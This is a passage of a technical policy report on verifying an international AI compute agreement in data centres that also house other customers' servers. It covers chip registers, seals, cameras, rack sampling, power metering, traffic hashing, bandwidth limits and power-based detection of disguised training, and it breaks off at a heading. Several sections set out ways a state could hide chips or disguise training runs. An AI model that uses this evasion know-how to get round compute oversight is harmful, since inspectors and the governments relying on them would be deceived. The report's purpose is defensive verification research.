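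Nuclear inspectors learned that checking only declared facilities is not enough. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. However, an earlier IAEA system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, including Iraq's. Many states have since accepted additional protocols, under which they also declare some neighbouring non-nuclear facilities and open them to inspection. Under the model protocol, states describe every building on a nuclear site. The IAEA thus responded to its failures by collecting more information about neighbouring facilities, without asking states to move them.

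Similarly, the owner of a mixed data centre could confidentially report all the hardware in it, including AI chips, host processors, storage, network equipment and cooling systems. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares this with the inventories of nuclear material that states give the IAEA. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low at present because no central body could demand such reports. The draft agreement would create one, so the harder problem would probably be persuading the bank to let its landlord report its servers.

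Baker estimates that AI inspections could require similar or less funding and interruption to facilities than states accept for nuclear inspections. The estimate assumes that the rules apply only to large-scale AI development in data centres and that ordinary chips don't provide a loophole. Baker also relies on verification mechanisms built into the chips, but Scher and colleagues consider these mechanisms too insecure today. Baker adds that governments are likely to tolerate less expense for AI than for nuclear weapons, as long as they treat AI security as a lower priority.

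## Counting AI chips and finding undeclared ones in a mixed facility

In a mixed facility, registered AI chips are fairly easy to check, because inspectors can read their labels and query them electronically. To find unregistered ones, inspectors have to search racks, watch the entrances or look for electricity use that the declared equipment doesn't explain. Other hardware in the facility, such as a bank's servers, makes unregistered chips harder to find.

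Scher and Thiergart expect that an agreement could not rely mainly on outside surveillance, because a state could too easily hide AI chips among other computers. Koopmanschap and Barten say that data centres stand out on satellite images mainly because of their cooling equipment. A mixed facility already has cooling for its ordinary servers, so a few hundred extra chips would hardly change how it looks from above. But inspectors at a declared site at least know which building to search.

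The calculations below use an imaginary site with 5,000 registered H100s in 156 racks and 4,000 racks of ordinary servers. Many of the ordinary racks are partly empty. On average, each holds six servers that together draw 3 kilowatts, for a total of 24,000 servers and 12 megawatts.

| Step | What it establishes | Sign of a problem | What separation adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor plan and register | What the owner claims | Totals that don't match delivery records | A shorter floor plan |
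| Initial count | The registered servers are present | Missing or extra servers | Little |
| Identity checks | The chips are genuine and match the register | A dead server, or a wrong electronic identity | Almost nothing |
| Seals | Nobody has opened a server since the last visit | A broken or replaced seal | Fewer seals that technicians have to break |
| Cameras | Nobody has moved chips within view | Unannounced work, or a gap in the footage | Fewer people passing the racks |
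| Monitored entrances | No AI chips have come or gone without notice | An AI chip in an ordinary delivery | Far fewer deliveries to search |
| Random search | Large numbers of undeclared chips are unlikely | One AI chip in an ordinary rack | Almost no ordinary racks to search |
| Power accounting | The declared equipment explains the electricity use | An unexplained load | Removal of a large, unpredictable load |
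| Location reports | A chip is within a certain distance of a known server | A late or missing reply | Almost nothing |

### A register that has to balance

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an inspection procedure for American export controls that treaty inspectors could adapt. Before the visit, the owner sends a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the shipping and receiving logs that show when the chips arrived.

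In a mixed facility, the map should cover every rack, including the ordinary ones. For each of the bank's racks, a rack number, a power circuit and a statement that the rack contains no AI chips would be enough, without a list of servers, because an inspector can check the statement by opening the rack.

These documents prove nothing by themselves, but inspectors can check them against other records. Because the draft requires approval for transfers and certificates for destroyed chips, the figures for a site should balance:

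chips delivered − approved transfers out − certified destructions = chips on the register

The IAEA does similar bookkeeping for nuclear material. Krawec explains that each facility lists the type, quantity, form and exact location of its material, along with any changes since the last report. The agency then compares these lists with what its inspectors measure.

Delivery records for chips are less complete. Avellar and Grunewald point out that American export filings show how many chips a company has received over the years, not how many it has on site now. If the filings show 6,000 chips and the register shows 5,000, the owner may have sold 1,000 of them long before the agreement. The gap gives inspectors a reason to ask for sales records, but it doesn't show whether the missing chips are still on site.

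### Counting the chips and checking their identity

If counting a server takes 15 minutes, the time assumed earlier for moving one, four inspectors could count the site's 625 AI servers in about a week. Scher and Thiergart think governments could organise such counts in less than a year, given strong political will. The ordinary racks add little work, because the floor plan shows where the AI servers are.

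A label with the right serial number doesn't prove that a server is real. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald summarise the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Although unproven, these allegations show why inspectors should check who is guiding them, look for tampered labels and make sure that the machines work.

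A stronger check is to ask the chip itself. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains how this works on Nvidia's recent GPUs:

1. Each GPU has a secret key in its hardware and a certificate that identifies it.
2. The GPU combines its secret with measurements of its firmware (its built-in software) to produce a second key.
3. It uses the second key to sign a report about its firmware and driver.
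4. The inspector's computer checks the signature through a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU and three from Nvidia's driver.

According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a valid report shows that the computer is communicating with a genuine Nvidia GPU. It doesn't show that the GPU is in the server in front of the inspector, since the reply could come over the network from another building. Inspectors could disconnect the server's network cables and query it directly. They should also include a new random number in each request, so that nobody can replay an old answer.

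This check is reliable only if the key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 has a suitable key but suspect that a well-resourced state could extract it from existing chips. Another device could then use the key to impersonate the chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a sensible compromise for routine work, which is to screen by serial number first and then confirm with the electronic check.

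They also propose picking serial numbers at random and requiring the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. At a treaty site with resident inspectors, the owner could hand over the chosen chip the same day. This would disturb the site very little. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, technicians would already replace 22 or 23 of the 5,000 H100s every year.

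Separating AI chips from other hardware barely helps these identity checks, which work the same way whatever hardware is nearby. The checks can't find unregistered chips, because an inspector can't query a chip without knowing it is there.

### Seals, cameras and entrances

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready for use today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Seals, cameras and guarded entrances are meant to cover the time between counts.

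A tamper-evident seal across a server's lid shows whether someone has opened the server, though it can't prevent them from doing so. Technicians have to open servers for repairs, so a broken seal doesn't prove a violation. Inspectors would look for a matching entry in the repair log and check the chips inside again.

Seals work best on machines that people rarely open. If GPU faults were the only reason to open an AI server, the site's technicians would break a seal about every 16 days. Fans, memory and network cards fail too, so they would break seals more often than that. If 5% of the ordinary servers needed repair each year, technicians would open 1,200 of them, or about five every working day. Permanent seals on the ordinary servers would create a lot of work for little information. Temporary seals on these servers are more useful during a search, because they stop anyone from moving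 chips into racks that the inspectors have already checked.

Cameras can show who opened a server and what they took out. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to point them at the AI chips to detect removals, additions and tampering. At 20 racks to a row, the site has eight rows of AI racks and 200 rows of ordinary racks. Covering only the eight AI rows is easy and keeps most of the other customers' equipment out of the footage, but the cameras would miss someone installing undeclared chips in the other 200.

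The owner could also try to send inspectors false footage. Avellar and Grunewald consider computer-generated video a serious threat to remote inspection and suggest several defences:

- Each camera signs its footage with a key stored in its hardware.
- Each camera is in view of at least one other, so that tampering with it is also on film.
- Inspectors ask staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack.
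- Laser scanners watch the boundary around the racks, so that a cheat would have to deceive two kinds of sensor at once.

The IAEA already uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings to watch nuclear material. Avellar and Grunewald report that its cameras aren't sold commercially. They found an ordinary security camera with some of the features they want, but couldn't confirm that it records its location and the time in the footage.

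Laser scanners suit a cage or a separate hall, because both have a clear boundary that people seldom need to cross. In a row where AI servers stand next to the bank's, the bank's technicians would set off the alarm whenever they worked on their servers. Separation therefore makes the scanners more practical, but a locked cage provides most of that benefit.

Entrance monitoring is the only one of these three measures that can keep undeclared chips out of the building. Scher and Thiergart cite START I as a precedent, because it let inspectors permanently monitor the exits of certain missile factories. They think joint monitoring of data-centre entrances could be ready within two years. The factory inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile, but inspectors at a data centre would also have to check bags, because an AI chip on a plug-in card fits in a briefcase.

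Monitoring the entrance is much harder when a building also holds ordinary servers. If owners replace ordinary servers every five years, 4,800 new ones arrive at the site each year, or about 18 per working day. Inspectors would have to open or X-ray them all to be sure that none contains an AI chip. If the building held only the 625 AI servers, replaced every four years, inspectors would see about three new servers a week. Putting the AI servers in a cage inside a mixed building wouldn't reduce the work in this way, because someone could still take a chip to the racks outside the cage. A separate building with its own loading dock is much better for entrance monitoring.

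### How many ordinary racks to search

Inspectors have to search some of the ordinary racks, because nobody can watch every entrance perfectly and AI chips may already have been in those racks before the inspectors arrived. They can learn a lot from a random sample, provided the owner can't predict which racks they will choose.

Let *N* be the number of ordinary racks, *d* the number that contain undeclared chips, and *n* the number that inspectors search. The chance that the sample leaves out any particular rack is 1 − *n*/*N*. If *d* is small compared with *N*, the chance that it leaves out all *d* racks is approximately:

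(1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*

The inspectors decide how large a chance of missing everything they can accept, and call it *β*. Setting the expression equal to *β* and solving for *n* gives:

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*d*))

This slightly overstates the number of searches required, so it errs on the safe side.

With 4,000 racks and a 5% chance of missing everything, the result depends mainly on how many racks contain the hidden chips:

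| Undeclared chips | Racks that contain them | Searches for a 5% chance of missing all | Searches for a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, with 8 in each rack | 125 | 95 | 50 |
| 1,000, with 32 in each rack | about 31 | 370 | 200 |
| 1,000, with 72 in each rack | 14 | 770 | 430 |
| 16, with 1 in each rack | 16 | 680 | 380 |
| 16, with 8 in each rack | 2 | 3,110 | 2,210 |
| 16 in one rack | 1 | 3,800 | 3,200 |

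If a search takes half an hour per rack, four inspectors can search 370 racks in just over a week. Searching 3,800 would take them about 12 weeks, so they might as well search all 4,000. Sampling is therefore practical for finding a thousand hidden chips but not for finding sixteen, the draft's threshold.

Electrical limits make the search easier. Thirty-two H100s and their servers draw about 42 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary rack is usually built for. If the wiring can support only one eight-chip server per rack, an owner has to spread 1,000 chips over 125 racks, and inspectors need to search only 95 racks. Inspectors should check the power circuits first and search every rack whose circuits can supply much more electricity than those of its neighbours.

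The formula also assumes that an inspector who searches the right rack always finds the chips. If inspectors miss them a fifth of the time, the number of searches needed rises from 370 to about 460. With only one hidden rack, even searching the whole building once wouldn't reduce the risk of missing the chips to 5%. A plug-in card inside an ordinary-looking server is much easier to miss than an eight-chip server, so each of the 680 searches listed in the table for single chips would take longer.

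### How often to repeat the search

Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training, according to Scher and colleagues' figures. If inspectors searched 370 random racks every month, their chance of finding a single hidden rack would be 9% in any one month, about 69% over a year and 90% over two years. They would probably find it before a prohibited run could finish. However, 16 chips would pass the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in the first eight days.

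A monthly search would almost certainly find a larger cluster of 1,000 hidden H100s, but these need only 11.7 days to reach 10^24, so the owner could finish the run and remove the chips before the next inspection. Random searches are most useful against small, slow clusters, and inspectors need a method that works continuously to catch large, fast ones.

### What separation does to the search

Separation moves the 4,000 ordinary racks to another building, so inspectors no longer have to search them in the AI building. But a state can still hide AI chips among the ordinary servers in that other building, which has no resident inspectors, no cameras and no one watching the entrance.

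Under the draft's rules, a hidden chip is easier to prosecute in a mixed facility than in an ordinary data centre. A few AI chips may be legal in an ordinary data centre, but in a mixed facility with 5,000 registered H100s, even one unregistered H100 is a discrepancy.

Separation removes some advantages of hiding undeclared chips among declared ones. In a mixed building, undeclared chips can share the declared chips' fast network, cooling and specialised staff, and deliveries of AI equipment don't look strange. Each of these would be more conspicuous in a building of ordinary servers. This is a good reason to separate the hardware, but the number of racks that inspectors avoid searching overstates the benefit, because most of the reduction in searching comes from deciding not to search the ordinary building routinely. Inspectors have to be confident that this is safe.

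### Power accounting

Electricity meters can detect a large cluster on the day somebody switches it on. The inspectors add up what the declared equipment should draw and compare the total with the meter:

unexplained load = measured power − expected AI load − expected load of everything else

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list energy monitoring among ten ways to check compliance, but caution that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Scher and Thiergart say power accounting is difficult when a site mixes AI chips with other chips, or older AI chips with newer, more efficient ones. Separating AI chips from other hardware would solve only the first problem.

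Ordinary servers are a problem because nobody knows exactly how much power they should draw. A good meter may be accurate to within 1%, but the power the bank's servers use depends on how busy they are, which changes between day and night and at the end of the month. The inspectors would need to predict this load closely without knowing much about the bank's business.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is 1.3 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server. Assume the inspectors can predict the site's 12 megawatts of ordinary load to within 5%. That leaves an uncertainty of 600 kilowatts:

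600 kW ÷ 1.3 kW per chip ≈ 460 chips

An owner could run about 460 undeclared H100s in this margin, nearly 30 times the draft's threshold.

The AI chips' consumption is uncertain too, since a chip that is waiting for data uses less electricity than a busy one. The 5,000 registered H100s should draw about 6.5 megawatts. A 5% error in that estimate is 325 kilowatts, the consumption of 250 chips. If this error is independent of the 600-kilowatt error for the ordinary servers, the combined uncertainty is the square root of 600² + 325², about 680 kilowatts or 525 chips. Moving the ordinary servers out would roughly halve the number of chips that could be hidden within the uncertainty, from 525 to 250.

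At this site, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would draw 1,300 kilowatts and show up immediately, even with the ordinary servers present. A cluster of 400 would show up only once the ordinary servers were separated out. Sixteen chips would draw about 21 kilowatts, which is 0.1% of the mixed site's load and 0.3% of the AI chips' load, so a whole-site meter would not reveal them in either case. The 5% figure is an assumption, but to detect 16 chips even at an AI-only site, inspectors would have to predict its consumption to within about 0.3%, which is probably unrealistic.

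### Meters on each row

Inspectors can detect hidden AI chips much better if they meter each row separately. A row of 20 ordinary racks at this site draws 60 kilowatts, so an uncertainty of 5% is 3 kilowatts. Two hidden AI servers with 16 chips between them would add 21 kilowatts, seven times the uncertainty. Even if the owner removed six ordinary servers to make room, the row's load would rise by 18 kilowatts.

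The same meters work less well on the AI racks. A row of 20 full racks draws about 830 kilowatts, so a 5% error is 42 kilowatts, enough to power 32 chips. Sixteen extra chips are therefore harder to detect there than among the bank's servers. This is less of a problem because inspectors already count every server in the AI rows.

An owner could get around the row meters by spreading 16 chips over 16 rows, so that each row's load rises by only 1.3 kilowatts. But that puts undeclared chips in 16 racks instead of one, so the random search has to check only 680 racks to find a chip, rather than 3,800.

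The site would need about 200 power meters for its ordinary rows. Colocation companies often already meter their tenants' electricity for billing, but inspectors couldn't rely on meters that the owner controls. They would have to install their own or seal and test the existing ones, and trace the cables as they would for a cage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists power meters among the sensors that could support an agreement, but warns that suitable devices still have to be designed or chosen, then made and installed. Its plan is also more ambitious, because it uses the readings to check how much computing the AI chips have done.

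Two hundred power meters would cost far less than a new building. If the only aim is to detect undeclared chips, an owner who agrees to meter every row has a strong case for keeping AI chips and other hardware in the same facility. Scher and Thiergart's objection to power accounting applies fully only when a single meter covers everything.

### Location reports from the chips

Inspectors could check a chip's location remotely instead of visiting it. Avellar and Grunewald describe the leading method. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. At the speed of light in optical fibre, a chip that replies within one millisecond can't be more than about 100 kilometres away.

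A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is within a certain distance. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away or just that the network is busy. Avellar and Grunewald add that someone cheating could use fast private links to make a chip seem closer to a permitted place, or take control of a landmark server and falsify the measurements. They recommend registering each chip at a specific address and placing many landmark servers near countries where smuggling is likely.

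The method doesn't depend on the hardware around the chip, because a reply takes the same time whether the next rack contains AI chips or payment servers. But it can't show which room a chip is in. Moving a chip 100 metres, from a monitored hall to the bank's server room, changes the round trip by about a microsecond, which is far too little to distinguish from ordinary network delays. Location reports could therefore show that a chip has left the region, but not that an owner has complied with a separation rule within a building or campus.

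Requiring every new chip to report from the day of its installation could indirectly help inspectors find undeclared chips, because a chip that had left the factory but never reported would stand out. Inspectors would know its serial number and last recorded owner. But chips can't report while in a warehouse or on a lorry, so a missing report isn't suspicious at first. Many older chips might also never get the necessary software.

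By September 2026, developers had built a simple prototype for the H100, and Nvidia had confirmed that it was working on its own version, which would reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, but Avellar and Grunewald still described it as a bill in September.

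Avellar and Grunewald rate location reports as highly effective and think governments could introduce them within about a year. Scher and Thiergart were more cautious in 2024. They estimated two to four years and doubted whether current chips could protect their keys. The two pairs differ mostly because they expect different people to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, and a check can do that even if some smugglers defeat it. Scher and Thiergart consider a government that keeps the chips in its own buildings and has billions of dollars to spend on taking them apart. An agreement between the United States and China has to withstand cheating by such a government, so for now location reports can only supplement on-site inspections.

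## Checking what the AI chips are doing when other servers share the network

Once inspectors have counted the AI chips in a building, they need to know whether anyone is using them for banned training. They can record the data that enters and leaves the chips, re-run some of the owner's declared jobs, limit the speed of the network links, or measure the chips' electricity use. Other servers on the network, such as a bank's, interfere with some of these checks, and how much depends mainly on where the inspectors put their equipment.

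If the AI servers have their own network, inspectors can monitor it without monitoring the network used by other customers, such as a bank. This probably gives most of the benefit of putting the AI servers in a separate building, at least for checks that rely on network traffic.

### Choosing the monitoring boundary

A monitoring boundary is a line around the hardware that inspectors want to check. Inspectors record or measure what crosses it and treat everything inside as one unit. The table compares possible boundaries for the imaginary site with 5,000 registered H100s and 24,000 ordinary servers.

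| Boundary | Units to monitor | What crosses it | How unrelated servers interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 5,000 | Data for every step of the calculation | Hardly at all |
| AI server | 625 | Prompts, answers, files, and exchanges with other AI servers | Only by exchanging data with the AI server |
| Rack | 156 | The same, except for exchanges within the rack | Also by standing in the same rack |
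| AI network | 1 | Prompts, answers, files and the results of agents' tools | Only by exchanging data with the AI servers |
| Building | 1 | All of that, plus the bank's payments and email | Their traffic and electricity use mix with those of the AI servers |

Narrow boundaries give the most detail but are hard to monitor. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors who wanted to record the traffic of single chips would have to modify links that carry terabytes a second and often use proprietary technology. Links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second and are easier to modify, but a recorder would still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples.

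A boundary around the AI network needs far fewer recorders, because traffic between the chips stays inside it. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests that boundaries for inference could be as small as a few hundred AI chips. For training, inspectors would need either a boundary around the whole cluster or recorders on its fastest internal links.

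A whole training run can take place inside a wide boundary, or inside a separate building, while little data goes in or out. Inspectors therefore need re-runs or power readings to find out what is happening inside.

### Recording traffic and committing to it

Cankaya's recording system works like this:

1. A request to a model enters through a link that has a network tap, a device that copies the traffic. The answer leaves through the same link.
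2. The tap turns each group of data packets into a hash, without interpreting the contents.
3. The hashes go to both the inspectors and the owner. The owner recalculates them to make sure that the tap hasn't sent out anything else.
4. The owner keeps the original data and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of traffic was, such as an answer or a file download.
5. At any later time, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The owner has to feed the matching data into a sealed group of computers at the site.
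6. Those computers check the data against the hashes, re-run the job and report whether the results match. The data itself never leaves the facility.

The hashes commit the owner to a record before anyone knows which part of it the inspectors will check. Changing a single bit of the data would produce a different hash, so the owner can't rewrite the record afterwards.

If the owner can't produce data that matches a hash, Cankaya counts this as a failed check. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different answer, either the owner made a false declaration or there was a technical fault, and the two governments need an agreed procedure for finding out which. The sealed group contains computers from the owner, the inspectors and a third party, because neither side trusts the other's hardware. If their results differ, the computers release nothing and an investigation begins.

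Much of the equipment already exists. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange company, has used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp the traffic on its network. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. But Cankaya published the paper as a draft to attract criticism, and engineers still have to build the combined system and test it against a determined government.

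Unrelated servers are a serious problem for this method if they share the monitored link. Inspectors can check an AI model's answer by running the same model on the same prompt. They can't check a bank's payments this way, so they would have to accept the manifest's label for that traffic. An owner could then send model files or training data through the link and label them as payments.

The bank's servers would also produce far more traffic than the AI servers. If each of the 24,000 ordinary servers exchanges an average of 10 megabits a second with the outside world, their traffic totals 240 gigabits a second (Gbit/s). Suppose the AI servers write 100,000 tokens a second and send each token in its own 300-byte message, most of it addressing and formatting. Their traffic would total 240 megabits a second (Mbit/s), a thousandth as much. An owner who had to keep 90 days of records would need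 about 230 terabytes of storage for the AI traffic and 230 petabytes for the bank's.

Cankaya's cost estimate assumes that total traffic on a monitored link is at most about 100 times the traffic from AI requests and answers. On these figures, total traffic would be ten times that limit if the tap were on the building's shared connection, but could easily be within it if the tap were on a separate AI network.

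Some unrelated traffic remains even then. Cankaya lists engineers' remote logins, file transfers, job-management messages and other cloud customers' data, all of which can pass through a single AI server's link. The paper leaves open how much of each there is in a real data centre. This could be measured fairly cheaply at a few willing sites, and the results would help a lot in judging whether this method works in mixed facilities.

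### Re-running declared jobs

Re-running a declared job checks whether it produces the results the owner claims. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that inspectors can pick two consecutive checkpoints at random, start from the earlier one and repeat the training with the declared code and data. The resulting model should be very close to the later checkpoint. For inference, inspectors repeat a random sample of prompts.

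A small sample can expose large-scale cheating. If 1% of the stretches between checkpoints are false, re-running 300 of them at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one false stretch.

A matching result doesn't quite prove that the training happened as declared, because an owner could write code that copies in numbers prepared beforehand. To make this harder, inspectors can require the model's initial parameters and the order of the training data to be random, so that the owner can't prepare a false record around an order they chose. They can also look for sudden jumps in the parameters and check that the model remembers its most recent training data unusually well, as models do after real training. Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments, and someone may find a way round them.

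Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the model produces its own data during training, so nobody can fix a random order for that data in advance. This gap is serious because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train agents.

The bank's servers barely affect inspectors' ability to re-run a declared job, because they need only the job and some trusted hardware to repeat it on. A physics simulation that the owner runs on AI chips also causes little difficulty, because inspectors can repeat it from one saved state to the next.

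Ordinary servers that run tools for AI agents do matter, however. Suppose an agent searched a website during training and the website has since changed. A re-run would get a different search result and diverge from the original training run. If the tool servers are outside the monitoring boundary, the original result crossed a monitored link, so the owner has a copy that matches a hash. Inspectors can use this copy as an input instead of running the tool again. If the tool servers are inside the boundary, the owner has to record their results separately.

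### Accounting for the remaining chip time

Re-runs check only the jobs that the owner declares, so inspectors also have to ask whether those jobs explain all the time the chips were working. One formula in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves. It ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Inspectors have to assume a high value, because otherwise an owner could finish the declared work faster than expected and secretly use the chips in the spare time.

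The 5,000 H100s provide 120,000 chip-hours a day. If the inspectors assume 50% utilisation but an honest owner achieves only 40%, the declared jobs would appear to account for only 96,000 chip-hours. The other 24,000 would be enough for 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP with 16-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, more than four times the draft agreement's threshold for requiring approval. The owner couldn't prove from these figures alone that they had done nothing wrong.

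Inspectors can reduce this error by studying similar jobs or helping the owner run the chips more efficiently. They can also estimate the number of operations from electricity use. For this, they should meter the AI chips as directly as possible. If a meter also covers CPUs and cooling equipment, inspectors have to estimate how much electricity those use and subtract it. If it covers the whole building, they also have to estimate and subtract what the bank's servers use.

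### Limiting bandwidth

Inspectors could restrict the network so that large training runs become too slow to be practical, instead of studying what the chips are doing. When several groups of chips train one model, each group works on different data, and the groups then exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter. Inference needs much less communication between groups, because only the prompts and answers have to move.

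For a model with 100 billion parameters, the difference is large:

- **Text.** At 32 bits a token, 100,000 tokens a second need 3.2 Mbit/s.
- **Gradients.** One exchange of 100 billion 16-bit gradients moves 1.6 trillion bits in each direction. This takes 64 seconds at 25 Gbit/s, or 5.8 days at 3.2 Mbit/s.

Two groups of chips could therefore still exchange gradients about once a minute over a link just below 25 Gbit/s, the draft's threshold for a single cluster. The draft would also count them as one cluster if they worked on the same job, but inspectors would have to discover that they did.

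Scher and Thiergart worked through a similar example for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Each group of 128 H100s would have to send 131 gigabytes of gradients a second to keep up with normal training, about 1.5 million times the 85 kilobytes a second it needs for text. To allow for better training methods, they assumed that developers could compress gradients 100-fold and exchange them 100 times less often. On that basis, they suggested a limit of 1 Mbit/s in each direction, which would still make training roughly 100 times slower.

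The 5,000 H100s would form about 39 groups of this size, each with its own limit. A single limit around the whole AI network would stop the site from joining a training run elsewhere, but the chips inside could still train a model together. *Article VII* of the draft allows limits both between chips and between the chips and the data centre's network.

### How agents and storage narrow the gap

The example assumes that only text crosses the boundary, but agents need more. Some operate a computer by looking at screenshots. If the agents look at one 500-kilobyte screenshot for every 200 tokens they write, the chips receive 500 screenshots a second, which takes 2 Gbit/s. The table shows how quickly gradients could move if inspectors set the limit just high enough for each kind of traffic.

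| Permitted traffic | Limit | Time to exchange 100 billion gradients | Time with 100-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare text | 3.2 Mbit/s | 5.8 days | 83 minutes |
| Text in 300-byte messages | 240 Mbit/s | 1.9 hours | 67 seconds |
| Agents with pictures | 2 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Just below the draft's cluster test | 25 Gbit/s | 64 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

Suppose each training step takes 6 seconds and the groups exchange compressed gradients only once every 100 steps. If they keep computing during the exchange, they have 10 minutes to finish it. With a limit set for bare text, the exchange takes 83 minutes and training is about eight times slower. With either of the higher limits for text or pictures, the exchange finishes in time and the limit hardly slows training. If the groups need to exchange gradients only once every 500 steps, even the strictest limit makes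 training less than twice as slow.

The evidence for these methods comes from small models. Scher and Thiergart cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which researchers compressed gradients 117-fold while fine-tuning a model, and exchanged them only once every 500 steps for a 150-million-parameter model. With 1.1 billion parameters, exchanging them every 125 steps gave slightly worse results than normal training. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the savings may not multiply when the methods are combined. But these results are old, and inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved.

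Loading a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters from storage moves 1.6 trillion bits, as much as one exchange of its gradients. A link that can load the model in a minute can therefore also carry a full set of gradients in a minute. Under the 1 Mbit/s limit, however, Llama 3.1 would take about 75 days to load.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows high-speed traffic, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gbit/s, the model would load in 16 seconds. The owner could also use these periods to exchange gradients, but by then each group would have trained alone for about 28,000 steps, far more than in the experiments. Inspectors could record the traffic during these periods to check that it matches the declared model.

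Bandwidth limits can't work on a connection that the AI servers share with the bank. The limit would have to be high enough for the bank's 240 Gbit/s, and gradients would easily fit within that. The AI servers need their own connection, which can be in the same building as the bank's.

### Recognising training from its power use

Training and inference use electricity in different patterns. When many chips train a model together, they all calculate at once and then wait while they exchange gradients, so their power use rises and falls in a regular cycle, often about once a second. Power use during inference is less regular because users' requests arrive at different times.

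In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether power measurements could reveal what a chip was doing, using a single H200, an Nvidia AI chip similar to the H100. They clamped a probe around its power cables and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work (including leaving the chip idle). Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power use while the chip updated the model's parameters.

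They then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. They tested the software on each disguise after leaving that disguise out of its training data, and it still detected at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the four. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed long stretches of inference with updates to a small set of added parameters. The software detected this 48% to 88% of the time. An extra rule raised the figure to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this disguise, so it may not work as well against others. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

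Chips also report their own power use, temperature and activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to classify 152 workloads, made up of 93 training jobs (59 of which they had disguised), 40 inference jobs and 19 kinds of non-AI work. Gargiulo and Kulp report that the method averaged 98.2% accuracy across 20 families of disguise, but only 42.6% on the hardest. The method is cheap because it needs no new equipment, but the chips' owner controls the software that reads them and could falsify the readings. It is therefore much better suited to a cloud company checking its customers than to a treaty inspector checking a government.

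Inspectors are unlikely to get a probe onto every chip, so a power meter for the whole facility would be more practical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests this idea on simulated five-minute power traces, 200 with a large training run and 200 with inference in its place. Its method follows the training cycle as it speeds up and slows down. The method found at least 96% of the undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of the traces without a training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

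Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding the cycle. Only large changes in the amount of work per step hid a substantial share of the runs. The strongest version of this disguise escaped detection in 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the detection method still caught 87% of the runs. In a test on a very small language model, this disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

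| Experiment | Hardware | Sample | Without disguise | With disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | External probe on one H200 | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings | 97% accuracy | At least 99% of training found for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, before the extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nvidia chips' own readings | 152 workloads, 59 of them disguised | No separate figure | 98.2% accuracy on average; 42.6% for the hardest disguise |
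| Kimpson and colleagues | None; simulated facility meter | 200 traces of each kind | At least 96% of training found | 87% of runs found within a day for the strongest disguise |

None of the three experiments tested a mixed facility, and none used network traffic. Gargiulo and Kulp ran their non-AI workloads on the AI chip itself, not on neighbouring servers. Kimpson and colleagues added smaller AI jobs and a constant load to their simulation, but no ordinary servers with changing power use. The accuracy figures are therefore good evidence that training has a recognisable pattern, but they give little indication of whether inspectors could pick out that pattern in a building that also houses a bank's servers.

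### What the bank's servers do to the pattern

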